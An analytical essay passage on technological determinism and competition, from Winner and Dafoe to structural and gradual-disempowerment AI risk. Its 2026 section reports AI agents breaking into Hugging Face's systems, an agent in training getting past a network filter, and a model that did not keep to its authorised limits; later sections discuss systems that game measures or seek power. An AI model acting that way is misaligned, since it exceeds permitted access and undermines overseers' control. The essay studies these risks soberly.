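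*Epistemological Luddism* (Nordmann, 2021) reports that Winner later tried this with his students, asking them to give up for one week a technology they depended on and write down what they noticed. Nordmann also describes the coronavirus pandemic as a large-scale experiment of this kind, although nobody had chosen it. Many employers found that their staff could work from home, while many schools found that their pupils learned much less at home.

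The method has two important limits. Students who give up their phones while everyone else keeps theirs learn how it feels to be left out, not what life would be like if nobody had one. And because Winner rules out any danger to life, nobody can try it on a whole city's water or electricity, where dependence is greatest and the fear of what he calls apraxia is strongest. Engineers run safer versions. Netflix, for example, wrote a program that randomly switches off some of its own servers during working hours so that its staff can find weaknesses before they cause a real failure. But engineers run these tests to keep a service running, whereas Winner also wanted people to ask whether they needed it.

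Winner thought the most promising experiment was not to repair large systems when they break down. San Francisco came close to trying this with the Embarcadero Freeway, an elevated road that cut the city off from its waterfront. In 1986 voters rejected a plan to remove it. Three years later an earthquake damaged the road and forced the authorities to close it, which gave people a chance to see how the city managed without it. Merchants in Chinatown said they were losing customers and wanted it repaired. In 1990 the city's board of supervisors voted six to five to tear it down.

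## How competition can force adoption

San Francisco could tear down a freeway without much risk because no other city would have conquered it or taken over its trade as a result. A country that gives up its artillery beside a well-armed neighbour takes a much greater risk. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that this kind of rivalry can make technology appear to dictate history, even though people make every decision.

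### How rivals remove choices

Suppose ten neighbouring kings learn about cannon. Nine of them prefer cavalry, and the tenth buys a hundred guns. He takes two of his neighbours' fortresses and buys more guns with the taxes from their land. The other kings are still free to refuse cannon, but those who keep refusing lose their kingdoms. A century later every surviving king has cannon, and a historian might wrongly conclude that gunpowder itself had forced the kings to adopt it.

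Dafoe calls this explanation military–economic adaptationism. Firms can also force one another to adopt a technology by using it to undersell their rivals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he cited the old saying that technology merely opens a door, and added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which is itself in this kind of competition.

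His mechanism fills a gap in Ellul's account of automatism, which doesn't explain why officials rate methods as they do. Under strong rivalry, officials have reason to favor methods that provide soldiers and revenue, because a state that neglects these may not last long enough to defend its other values. The same reasoning implies that competition doesn't protect things that don't help competitors survive. For example, a mill can poison a river and kill its fish but still sell cheap cloth.

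Competition can spread a technology even if it doesn't benefit the people who adopt it. Dafoe mentions evidence that the spread of farming worsened the typical person's health for thousands of years. Farmers may have been shorter and sicker than hunters, but an acre of grain fed more people than an acre of hunting ground, so farmers could take the hunters' land.

Most people adapt before competition defeats them. Aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels rather than waiting for planes to crash, and governments copy a neighbour's weapon before the neighbour uses it. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. It makes competitive selection faster but also much harder to test. A general who warns that his country will fall behind may have judged the enemy correctly, or he may want a larger budget, as the American Air Force did during the "missile gap". Dafoe concedes that an observer could attribute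 the same behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness.

### When the mechanism applies

Dafoe complains that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" to dismiss one another, and that the label covers several different claims. In the interview he separates four:

- People can pursue political aims through design (technological politics). The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach rebels.
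- Large systems acquire momentum, in Hughes's sense.
- Unforeseen effects may push a society in one direction after another (Winner's technological drift).
- Some trends last for centuries whatever individuals want, such as the rise in the energy that societies use and the speed at which people travel.

Military–economic adaptationism is meant to explain long-term trends, which are supposed to continue whoever is in charge. The planners of the Paris boulevards, by contrast, acted deliberately, and other planners might have built something else.

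Dafoe thinks the scale at which scholars work largely explains why they disagree. Those who study one workshop find people arguing and choosing, while those who compare civilisations find trends that nobody chose. He imagines scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown stones, and who dismiss a colleague for noticing that the sea rises and falls with the Moon. The colleague is right about the tides, even if he can't yet say how the Moon moves water. The analogy is a fair defence of looking for large patterns, but tides come in about twice a day and the history of technology has happened only once, so it is much easier to mistake a coincidence for a law when studying technology.

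The mechanism also depends on strong rivals and enough time. A group partly protected from competition can keep a less competitive system until the disadvantage becomes too great. Dafoe's example, taken from Hughes, is Britain's system of small local power stations, which suited the country's preference for local government. Dafoe says this system lasted until the Second World War, but Parliament ordered a national grid in 1926. The First World War had exposed the weakness of the local systems, but Parliament acted eight years after it ended, largely to make electricity cheaper.

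Dafoe adds that competitive success does not guarantee a society's survival, since it can defeat all its rivals and still exhaust its soil. He also accepts that military competition has declined a lot in modern times. If he is right that competition can force societies to adopt technologies, countries today should have more freedom to refuse a technology than they had three hundred years ago, at least where economic competition is also weak.

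### Rivalry in Ellul, Mumford and Winner

In the same interview, Dafoe says that the older writers attributed agency to technology itself. This is unfair to Winner, who insisted that people act at every step, and it overlooks how often all three wrote about rivalry.

Ellul relied on the competition argument most. In *The Technological Society* he says that anyone who keeps to traditional methods enters a competition they are bound to lose, and that war and commerce carried Western technique to the rest of the world. But he treats competition as a sign of how powerful technique is, whereas Dafoe treats it as the cause of adoption. So if rivalry ended, Ellul would expect officials to go on choosing the most efficient method, while Dafoe would expect states to have some room to choose another.

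Mumford's modern megamachine depended on the threat of war, but ambition explains his original example, the Great Pyramid, better than competition does. Khufu could devote decades of his subjects' labour to a tomb partly because no neighbour was strong enough to take advantage of the waste.

Two of Winner's cases involve rivalry, one between Skolt herders with and without snowmobiles and the other between hostile defence establishments. But most of his explanations don't need a rival. Even under a single world government, people could depend on an electricity grid they don't understand and be afraid to change it. The argument from competition therefore adds to his theory rather than restating it.

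### How fast selection works

A calculation shows how slow the process can be. Suppose the countries using a new technology begin with 10 per cent of the world's output and grow by 3 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 1 per cent. The ratio of the adopters' output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 9 and rises by a factor of 1.03/1.01, or about 2 per cent, each year. After *t* years it is (1/9) × (1.03/1.01)^*t*, which gives these shares.

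| Years | Adopters' share of output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 50 | 23% |
| 100 | 44% |
| 150 | 68% |
| 200 | 85% |

The adopters account for more than half of the world economy after 112 years. A government that refused the technology would hardly notice a penalty during its term, and neither would governments two generations later. Even after 200 years, the countries that refused are about seven times as rich as when they started. Slower growth has made them a small part of the world economy but has not forced them to change anything. To make them change, the adopters have to conquer them, buy them out or make them envious.

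With a bigger advantage, the adopters' share of world output would rise faster. If they grew by 10 per cent a year, they would reach half of world output in about 26 years.

In the same example, if the adopters agree to hold their growth to 1 per cent for twenty years and then return to 3, they reach the halfway mark in year 132 instead of year 112, so the agreement delays the outcome only by the twenty years it lasts. A permanent tax that cut their growth to 2 per cent would delay the halfway mark until year 223. If an agreement removed the advantage, their share would stay at 10 per cent for as long as the agreement held.

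An agreement to give up a technology can be worth having even if a few countries refuse to join. Suppose these hold-outs start with 1 per cent of world output and the other countries grow by 1 per cent a year. The hold-outs would take 234 years to reach half of world output if they grew by 3 per cent a year, but only 54 years if they grew by 10 per cent. How much they matter therefore depends heavily on how much growth the others gave up.

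Countries can also copy one another, which this calculation leaves out. Copying usually spreads a technology faster than growth does, but it shrinks the adopters' advantage.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers from 1603 to 1867, seems to offer a natural test. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth, wrote that Japan had abandoned firearms for two centuries, which Kirkus Reviews called "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Portuguese traders had brought matchlock muskets to Japan in 1543. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979), Perrin believed that the Japanese soon had more and better guns than any European nation and used them more skillfully. He thought they gave guns up mainly because the samurai objected that a peasant could quickly learn to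 fire a musket and then kill a man who had spent his life mastering the sword.

Dafoe tells much the same story. In his version, the shogunate gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had forgotten how to make them.

Historians of Japan have rejected the claim that the country gave up guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, collects their evidence, much of it from counts made at the time. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the local warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and there were 586 guns there by 1836. Howell (2009) explains in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* that people regarded these guns mostly as farm tools for keeping boar and deer off the crops.

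The Japanese also still knew how to make guns. Gunsmiths went on supplying the shogunate, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry. Samurai studied marksmanship as a martial art, and the shogun's men fired a ceremonial salvo at New Year. Perrin was right that production fell a long way. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the blogger lupusyonderboy, who admires Perrin's book, repeats figures from it that suggest Japan made at most a few hundred guns a year for much of the eighteenth century. He also quotes the military historian Peter Lorge, who says that Perrin's view "was simply wrong".

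The Japanese kept their guns but largely stopped fighting with them and did little to improve them. This fits Dafoe's mechanism quite well. The Tokugawa had beaten the other warrior families by 1615, and after a rebellion in 1637–38 the country had no serious war for more than two centuries. The sea protected it from invasion. A lord who let his muskets grow old was at no disadvantage, because his neighbours' muskets were just as old and the shogun would have punished any lord who started a war.

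Japan's restriction of guns is much weaker evidence that a society can renounce a useful weapon. The shoguns restricted guns to control their subjects and former enemies, as a ruler who wanted to win would do anyway.

People in Japan did limit how they used the guns they still had. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to kill everyone in any village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. Enomoto also describes an informal understanding that villagers and their lord's men would not shoot at each other during protests, though villagers might fire guns as signals. The rebellion of 1637–38 was one of the few exceptions. Afterward, the lord of Karatsu took 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them as soon as he took office in 1639. This restraint lasted partly because the shogun had authority over both sides, and rival states have no such authority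 above them.

In July 1853 US Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan with four warships, two of them steamers, to demand that the country open its ports. He came back the next year with a larger fleet, and the shogunate signed a treaty. Dafoe considers this an unusually clear case of outsiders ending a society's freedom to choose. The shogunate fell within fifteen years. The new government bought Western machines, hired foreign experts and built a conscript army, and by 1905 Japan had defeated Russia.

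This part of Dafoe's argument survives the criticism of Perrin, but it is not really about giving up guns. Perry's advantage was in steam engines and heavy naval artillery, which Japan had never had. The shoguns would have had trouble stopping him even if they had ordered better muskets every year. Japan had fallen behind because industry had developed in countries with which it had little contact.

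Competition also left the Japanese much to decide. They had to be able to resist foreign navies, but that need did not determine who would govern. They fought a civil war over that question, and the winners ruled in the name of an emperor whose family had lacked real power for centuries.

### "The future of AI is already written"

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) goes further than Dafoe, arguing that machines which fully replace human workers are inevitable and that people should hurry them along. It compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, and their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers.

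They first argue that inventors discover technologies in a more or less fixed order, because each one depends on others. Like Kroeber, they point to inventions that several people made independently. For instance, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. They add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

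The comparison with the Aztecs leaves out that they had no iron tools and no wheeled carts, although people in the region put wheels on small clay figures. If two societies can differ this much for thousands of years, the order of invention can vary a lot. In 1521 Hernán Cortés and his many indigenous allies captured the Aztec capital, aided by smallpox. The conquest is better evidence for Dafoe's argument that rivals end such differences than for a fixed path that every society follows.

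Barnett and colleagues' second argument, about competition, is more careful. They argue that nobody can prevent a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They accept that governments have restricted nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. They think nuclear weapons are a better test because nothing else is as powerful. Human cloning seems to be an exception, but they say it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage.

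The growth example supports the word "quick", but nuclear weapons are a weaker example than Barnett and colleagues suggest. They are right that nobody prevented the weapon from being developed, but most countries have not adopted it. Nine have nuclear weapons, and more than 180 do not, including many that could build them. South Africa made six and dismantled them. Treaties and protection by nuclear-armed allies have given most governments reason to think they are safer without a bomb.

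For AI, the argument depends on a forecast that full automation will bring very rapid growth to whoever adopts it. If the forecast is right, a country that refuses to automate could fall behind within a generation. If the gain is closer to 2 percentage points a year, governments have much longer to decide what they want.

Barnett and colleagues also admit that people can delay a technology, but they treat the delay as if it hardly mattered. Twenty years is long enough to write laws, test machines and retrain a workforce. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can also change the order in which technologies arrive, so that the protective ones come first. Dafoe gives the example of the seat belt, which someone could have developed before the car. He thinks the idea is important but doubts it is often practical, because someone has to find two technical paths that would both work and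 then predict where each will lead.

### What AI developers did in 2026

AI companies offer a test of whether a company can stop developing a technology while its competitors continue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

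Dafoe's mechanism predicts a change like this, and it looks like vicarious selection, since Anthropic acted before a pause had let any rival overtake it. It also raises the difficulty Dafoe admitted, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a pause would really have ruined the company or whether its managers believed it would because they wanted to continue.

Later that year several companies did stop some of their work. In July, agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that it paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests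 of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company paused other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other work in which the models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). At the end of the month, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

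These decisions count against the simplest version of the argument, in which no developer can ever risk stopping. They are weaker evidence against Dafoe's version. A company that is two months ahead can stop for two weeks and still be ahead. Competition may even have encouraged the pauses, since customers and regulators have good reason to avoid a company whose product breaks into other people's computers. A company can also keep using a model it has not put on sale. On 6 October, for example, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026).

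The September pause is a better test than the one in August, because OpenAI set no end date and its rivals did not pause. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had further safeguards. If it resumes without them because a competitor has caught up, that will be a very clear example of Dafoe's mechanism. Waiting for them while losing customers would be evidence that a leading developer can put something else ahead of its competitive position.

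Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to share Dafoe's view of what one company can do alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Amodei left the speed of progress to be settled by agreement. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, although ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta had held back one of its models. An agreement without Meta might still give the other companies more time, but how much would depend on how far ahead Meta could get by staying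 out.

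## Which of these mechanisms appear in writing on structural AI risk

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm arising from incentives and institutions. Competition between AI companies, for example, can cause harm even if nobody misuses AI and every system works as its makers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called for a "structural perspective" on such risks. Analysts had usually divided the risks of AI into misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system does something nobody intended. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, and so to restraining the user or improving the engineer's work.

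One of their examples is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More careful engineers might have left the brake on, but they would have faced the same pressure.

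To find structural causes, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the danger would change much if one person behaved differently. If it wouldn't, they look for its source in the situation, as someone studying an avalanche might ask what made the slope so steep. This resembles Winner's claim that much the same steps will follow whoever is in charge, and it needs the same caution. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railway timetables of 1914 as an illustration, but the Kaiser was in fact able to halt his army, and they note that historians still debate how important the timetables were.

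Structural causes are also a matter of degree. The Uber crash was both an accident and a result of commercial pressure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that "structural risk" has vague boundaries if it means risks in which structural causes are especially important.

### Four warnings about a gradual loss of control

In the March 2019 blog post *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two ways AI could cause a catastrophe without suddenly overpowering humanity, a scenario he considered unlikely. First, machine learning may make people much better at getting "what we can measure", at the expense of what they can't measure. Second, training may produce systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. The argument about measurement is closer to those of Ellul,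 Mumford and Winner, because it does not require machines that seek power.

In 2021 Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, wrote about "multipolar" failure, which involves many AI systems and institutions instead of one dominant machine. In his story, companies replace their managers with AI because it works faster, and then prefer to trade with other automated companies for the same reason. Mines, factories and computer makers end up supplying one another and no longer need human workers or customers, but they still use up land, water and air. Critch called this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it would continue whichever people or machines filled the roles. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes one of its own ideas as essentially the same. In 2024 Critch said he believed there was a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually hand over control in a way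 that led to their extinction.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops the fullest version of the argument. It describes the economy, the state and culture as fairly well aligned with what people want, partly because of deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions that depend on human work and thought have to take account of people. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. People might stay rich but lose their say, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy because AI systems can use them more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction.

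*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is mainly about how rival states might deter one another from seizing an overwhelming lead in AI. It also has a short passage on the "erosion of control", in which companies and armies hand one decision after another to AI because each step saves time or money.

Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ellul, Mumford or Winner, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not mention them. The erosion-of-control passage cites only an earlier paper by Hendrycks, on why natural selection may favour AI over humans. Kulveit and colleagues may have drawn on Winner indirectly, since they cite Dafoe's 2015 article on technological determinism and Dafoe has discussed Winner's ideas. Christiano and Critch were writing blog posts, where a missing reference is weak evidence of what the writer had read. People who study similar institutions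 can reach similar conclusions independently, so resemblance alone doesn't show influence.

### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | In Ellul, Mumford or Winner | In writing on AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatism | Officials adopt the method with the best score | Machine learning pursues whatever people can measure | Sharpened |
| Dependency | People must supply whatever a technology needs | People can't switch AI off without losing their livelihoods | Mostly restated |
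| Reverse adaptation | People's aims change to suit the means | People get used to letting AI decide | Mostly left out |
| Created consent | Goods and advertising win people's support | Prosperity and AI companions make the loss of influence easier to accept | Restated |
| Incomprehension | Each specialist understands only a part | Hardly anyone understands even the parts | Sharpened |
| Competition | Those who keep to old methods lose | Firms and states that keep people in charge lose | Restated and made central |

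Ellul's technician compares the methods on a list and recommends the one that scores best. A machine-learning system can try far more methods, including some that no official would think of or dare to propose. One of Christiano's examples is the difference between preventing crime and reducing reported crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600. Extra patrols that prevent 100 burglaries would cut reports to about 540. An automated reporting service so tedious that a third of callers give up would cut them to 400 without preventing any burglaries. Police officers have manipulated crime figures too, but they know what the figures are for, and some will object to the manipulation. A system trained only to reduce the number of reports would rank the tedious service above the patrols.

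Christiano therefore gives a reason that Ellul does not for why a measure and its purpose would move further apart as methods improve. Kulveit and colleagues make the related point that where institutions already reward harmful results, AI may be better than people at producing them.

People and institutions have always found measurable goals easier to pursue than others. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* identifies the most important assumption in Christiano's argument, which is that this difference is much larger for machine learning. The critic was not persuaded that the resulting danger was likely enough to worry about. Developers can also train a model on people's judgements of its answers, which capture some things that a simple count misses. But approval is a measure too, and a model may learn to earn it by flattery. In Kentucky, a second test with no rewards attached showed that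 the school results were inflated. Much of the danger depends on whether people keep second measures like this for AI and act on them.

### Dependence and understanding

Hendrycks and colleagues describe dependence much as Winner did. In their account, AI first writes emails, then runs projects and departments, and finally manages supply chains too large for any person. By that stage, infrastructure and markets "cannot be disentangled from AI without risking collapse." They use Winner's example of the electricity grid, which people can't switch off without doing immense damage, and add that people will have lost the skills needed to take over again.

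Kulveit and colleagues show how this loss could begin before the machines are ready. They call it "anticipatory disinvestment". Suppose students expect AI to do most accounting within ten years. Fewer of them train as accountants, and universities close their courses. Firms then have to buy AI, even if it turns out worse than the students expected, because there are too few accountants to hire. This usefully extends Winner's technological imperative, in which people have usually adopted a technology before they begin to depend on it.

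The objections to Winner also apply here. Forecasts of need can be wrong, as they were for American nuclear reactors. A bank could keep enough trained staff to run its most important services without AI, much as a hospital keeps a generator. It might hesitate to pay for these staff if its competitors did not, but a regulator could require every bank to keep them.

Writers on AI risk describe a deeper loss of understanding than Winner does. In his account, nobody understands the whole of a technological society, but each part has specialists who understand it. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano imagines a world in which "there are very few humans who understand the most important domains." Kulveit and colleagues write that if AI drafts and interprets legislation, citizens may need AI to find out what their rights are, and anyone reviewing an official decision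 may need yet more AI.

In the earlier water company example, the councillors could have asked an independent engineer to check the company's claim. If the claim came from an AI system, they could ask another system. But this would help only if the two systems were unlikely to make the same mistake, and the councillors would still have to decide which to believe if they gave different answers. They could always measure the leaks without understanding either system. Failing to understand a system is most dangerous when there is no simple result to check, as when a government wants to know whether a new law is fair.

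### What happens to people's wants

Kulveit and colleagues say that an institution is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. Reverse adaptation is a problem for this definition, because if people came to want whatever AI supplied, their institutions would seem better aligned even as people's control over them shrank.

In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues accept that what people want is "significantly a product of our cultural context," but reply that one can still study how culture affects human welfare. That is reasonable, though it requires a standard of welfare that doesn't depend on what people currently want, which they don't supply. They discuss at length how AI might manipulate people, but not how people might gradually change their aims because doing so is convenient.

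Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) is much closer to Winner. He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's interests and gives better advice about work, food and love than people could give themselves. Ignoring it would usually make their lives worse, so they follow it and lose the ability to decide for themselves. He fears that "humans will become more like machines." Since his AI is benevolent, making AI systems share human goals would not solve the problem.

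Krook compares people who are content with this arrangement to the "happy slaves" of pro-slavery propaganda, and argues that nobody in captivity can be truly happy. The comparison is poor, because enslaved people could not leave, and those who called them happy were often defending slavery. Someone who follows an AI's advice may be truly happy and still have lost something. Nguyen's test for value capture is more useful. It would mean checking whether people ever change course when the advice serves them badly, and whether they would notice if it did.

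Created consent appears more clearly in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Like Mumford's magnificent bribe, rapid growth could give people "apparent prosperity, potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power." Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their wealth to influence politicians and the public, as Winner's large organisations did. They think AI could supply the affection, patience and understanding that many people don't get enough of from one another. An AI companion could persuade its user to rely on it more while seeming to be a friend, whereas a manufacturer of automatic garage doors had to advertise them.

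### Competition at every level

Writers on AI risk give competition a larger role than Mumford or Winner did. Kulveit and colleagues write of decision-makers who try to keep people involved: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." Hendrycks and colleagues make the same prediction for companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions, and for armies without automated defences. This is Dafoe's selection mechanism, applied to firms and offices as well as states.

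Kulveit and colleagues add that if only some countries limit AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies may be in places "where the population is most disempowered." A country could then keep institutions that serve its people but lose the power to defend them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want international agreements, and regard national restrictions mostly as a way to gain time.

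The word "eventually" does not specify how much time there would be. That depends heavily on the size of the advantage, as the earlier growth calculations showed. The pauses of 2026 showed that a leading developer can stop some work for weeks. Some of the pressure also comes from the law. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers must pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI. A parliament could change this by taxing AI, as they suggest.

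Laws could also remove some kinds of advantage. If every prescription needs a doctor's approval, for example, no hospital can save money by openly removing the doctors, but it could still do so by giving each doctor hundreds of prescriptions an hour to approve. Kulveit and colleagues expect this sort of evasion, because the more a rule costs to follow, the more people gain by getting round it. Inspectors would have to check how long doctors spent on each decision, as well as whether they had signed.

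### When institutions no longer need people

In the older accounts, people are always part of the system. Ellul's officials sign orders, Mumford's workers pull the ropes, and Winner's systems contain people who think and act. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if the system could run without people. They argue that institutions have served people largely because the institutions needed them, and that this is "hard to recognize because we have never seen its absence."

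In their account of the state, for example, a government needs money, so it has a reason to build schools that make its citizens more productive. It also needs police and soldiers, who can refuse to attack their neighbours. Citizens can therefore threaten to withhold taxes, work or obedience, even where they have no vote.

Suppose a government collects £100 billion a year, of which £80 billion depends on its citizens' work. A strike that stopped half of that work for a year would cost it £40 billion. If £95 billion later came from AI companies and only £5 billion from people's work, the same strike would cost £2.5 billion, and the government could probably wait for it to end.

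The nearest real example is what political scientists call a rentier state, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say such governments are less responsive to their people. Researchers disagree about how general this is. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that growing oil wealth did not usually make countries less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil wealth had helped dictators survive since the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries. Norway has stayed democratic, but it was a democracy before it found oil.

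Rentier states are also an incomplete test, because their rulers still need human soldiers and police. Several Gulf monarchies don't need their citizens' taxes but still give them free health care and well-paid public jobs. These benefits look like Mumford's bribe, and the rulers may provide them because they still fear revolt.

Being needed has not always protected people. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, workers were scarce. In England, wages rose despite a law meant to hold them down, and serfdom gradually disappeared. But in much of eastern Europe, landlords later tied peasants more tightly to the land. One common explanation is that western peasants were better able to move or resist, and that the value of peasants' labour gave them power only if they could withhold it. Public schooling may also have been less benevolent than it looks. Kulveit and colleagues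 cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan on public education, but she argues that governments often expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts to teach obedience.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample. The American government didn't need their labour, yet in the decade before Winner's book it spent a growing share of its budget on pensions and health care. Pensioners vote, and younger people support pensions partly because they expect to receive them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes matter only while officials, police and soldiers uphold the result, and that governments may replace these people too. If so, automating police forces and armies would threaten people's influence more than automating offices.

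### How much the older accounts can explain

Ellul's automatism explains why an organisation would replace a person with a machine that scores better. He also thought that vulgar newspapers keep people content among machines, which implies that organisations would have less reason to provide such comforts if they no longer needed the people. But Ellul worried mainly that people would adapt too well, and he assumed they would have work to adapt to.

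Mumford came closest, because his account of automation implied that rulers who replaced people with machines would have less reason to fear disobedience or to offer the bribe. But he has less to say about why companies would keep producing if most people had no wages to spend. In Critch's scenario, automated companies can keep producing by selling to one another. In a later version by Critch and Stuart Russell, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, the companies have "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being".

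Winner explains very well why people come to depend on large technical systems and then support them. He says much less about the power people have because these systems depend on them. For example, if lorries had driven themselves during the British fuel protests of 2000, there would have been no drivers to refuse to work, although farmers could still have blocked the depot gates.

None of the three explains why institutions served people reasonably well, partly because they did not think institutions did so. Kulveit and colleagues take their explanation from scholars of the state such as Charles Tilly, who traced political rights to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. For Kulveit and colleagues, AI would therefore end an arrangement that had mostly worked, while for someone who shares Ellul's view of modern society, it would continue a loss of freedom that was already far advanced.

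They also have to answer Marx and Melman, who thought that people lose control to other people. If AI systems obey their owners, those few people could gain the control that most people lose. Kulveit and colleagues mention this possibility but argue that the owners may lose control too, because AI's work will be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". They also cite Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners lost power to industrialists even though they started with most of the wealth. That example shows that ownership may not preserve power, but the change took generations and the landowners lost to other people, so it doesn't show that power can pass out of human hands.

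Hendrycks and colleagues propose a substitute for the power to strike. A government would give every citizen a key to a share of computing power that only that citizen could activate or lease out. People could then withhold computation as workers now withhold labour. The proposal addresses the right problem, but the government might cancel the keys or build computers that didn't need them. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar weakness in state payments to people whose jobs have gone, because citizens would depend more on the state while it depended less on them.

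### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios leave out the possibility that a society losing control in this way might fight back. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He says both are largely technologically deterministic and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". In his view, they include only positive feedback, which makes a change grow, and no negative feedback, which would slow or reverse it.

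Jedlička is the only one of these writers on AI who cites Ellul, Mumford or Winner. He cites Winner's book for the deterministic view that technology develops relatively "autonomously", but Winner heavily qualified that view.

The charge of determinism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues. In their account, companies adopt AI because it saves money and governments adopt it because they fear their rivals, not because technology follows its own internal logic. They also say that people can still intervene, and propose taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI may own and human oversight of important decisions. Jedlička's criticism is stronger when he uses "determinism" to mean a method of writing scenarios that gives priority to technical progress. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will become a competitive substitute for people in almost every role, and say much less about how politics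 might change which systems companies build.

His claim about feedback is wrong as a description of the text. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, elections, protests, coups and soldiers who refuse orders. They say that cultures which badly harmed their own members tended to disappear. They also devote a section to the objection that the economy, the state and culture might keep one another in check. All of these are forms of negative feedback. They argue that AI would weaken them, for example by helping governments predict unrest and stop it early.

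Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict during the transition. They explain why a revolt might fail against a government with automated police, but such a government would take time to emerge. If office workers lost their jobs while the police and army were still human, resistance would come when it was most likely to succeed. The order in which AI replaces different kinds of workers could therefore decide the outcome, but Kulveit and colleagues do not examine it.

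Their paper does give one reason to expect resistance to come late. In a simplified graph inspired by work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise as automation advances and then collapse before it is complete. If this happened, people would have little economic reason to rebel until shortly before they lost most of their power. But these wages are an average, and some groups would suffer much earlier. Jedlička notes that the people affected this time include highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers affected in the past.

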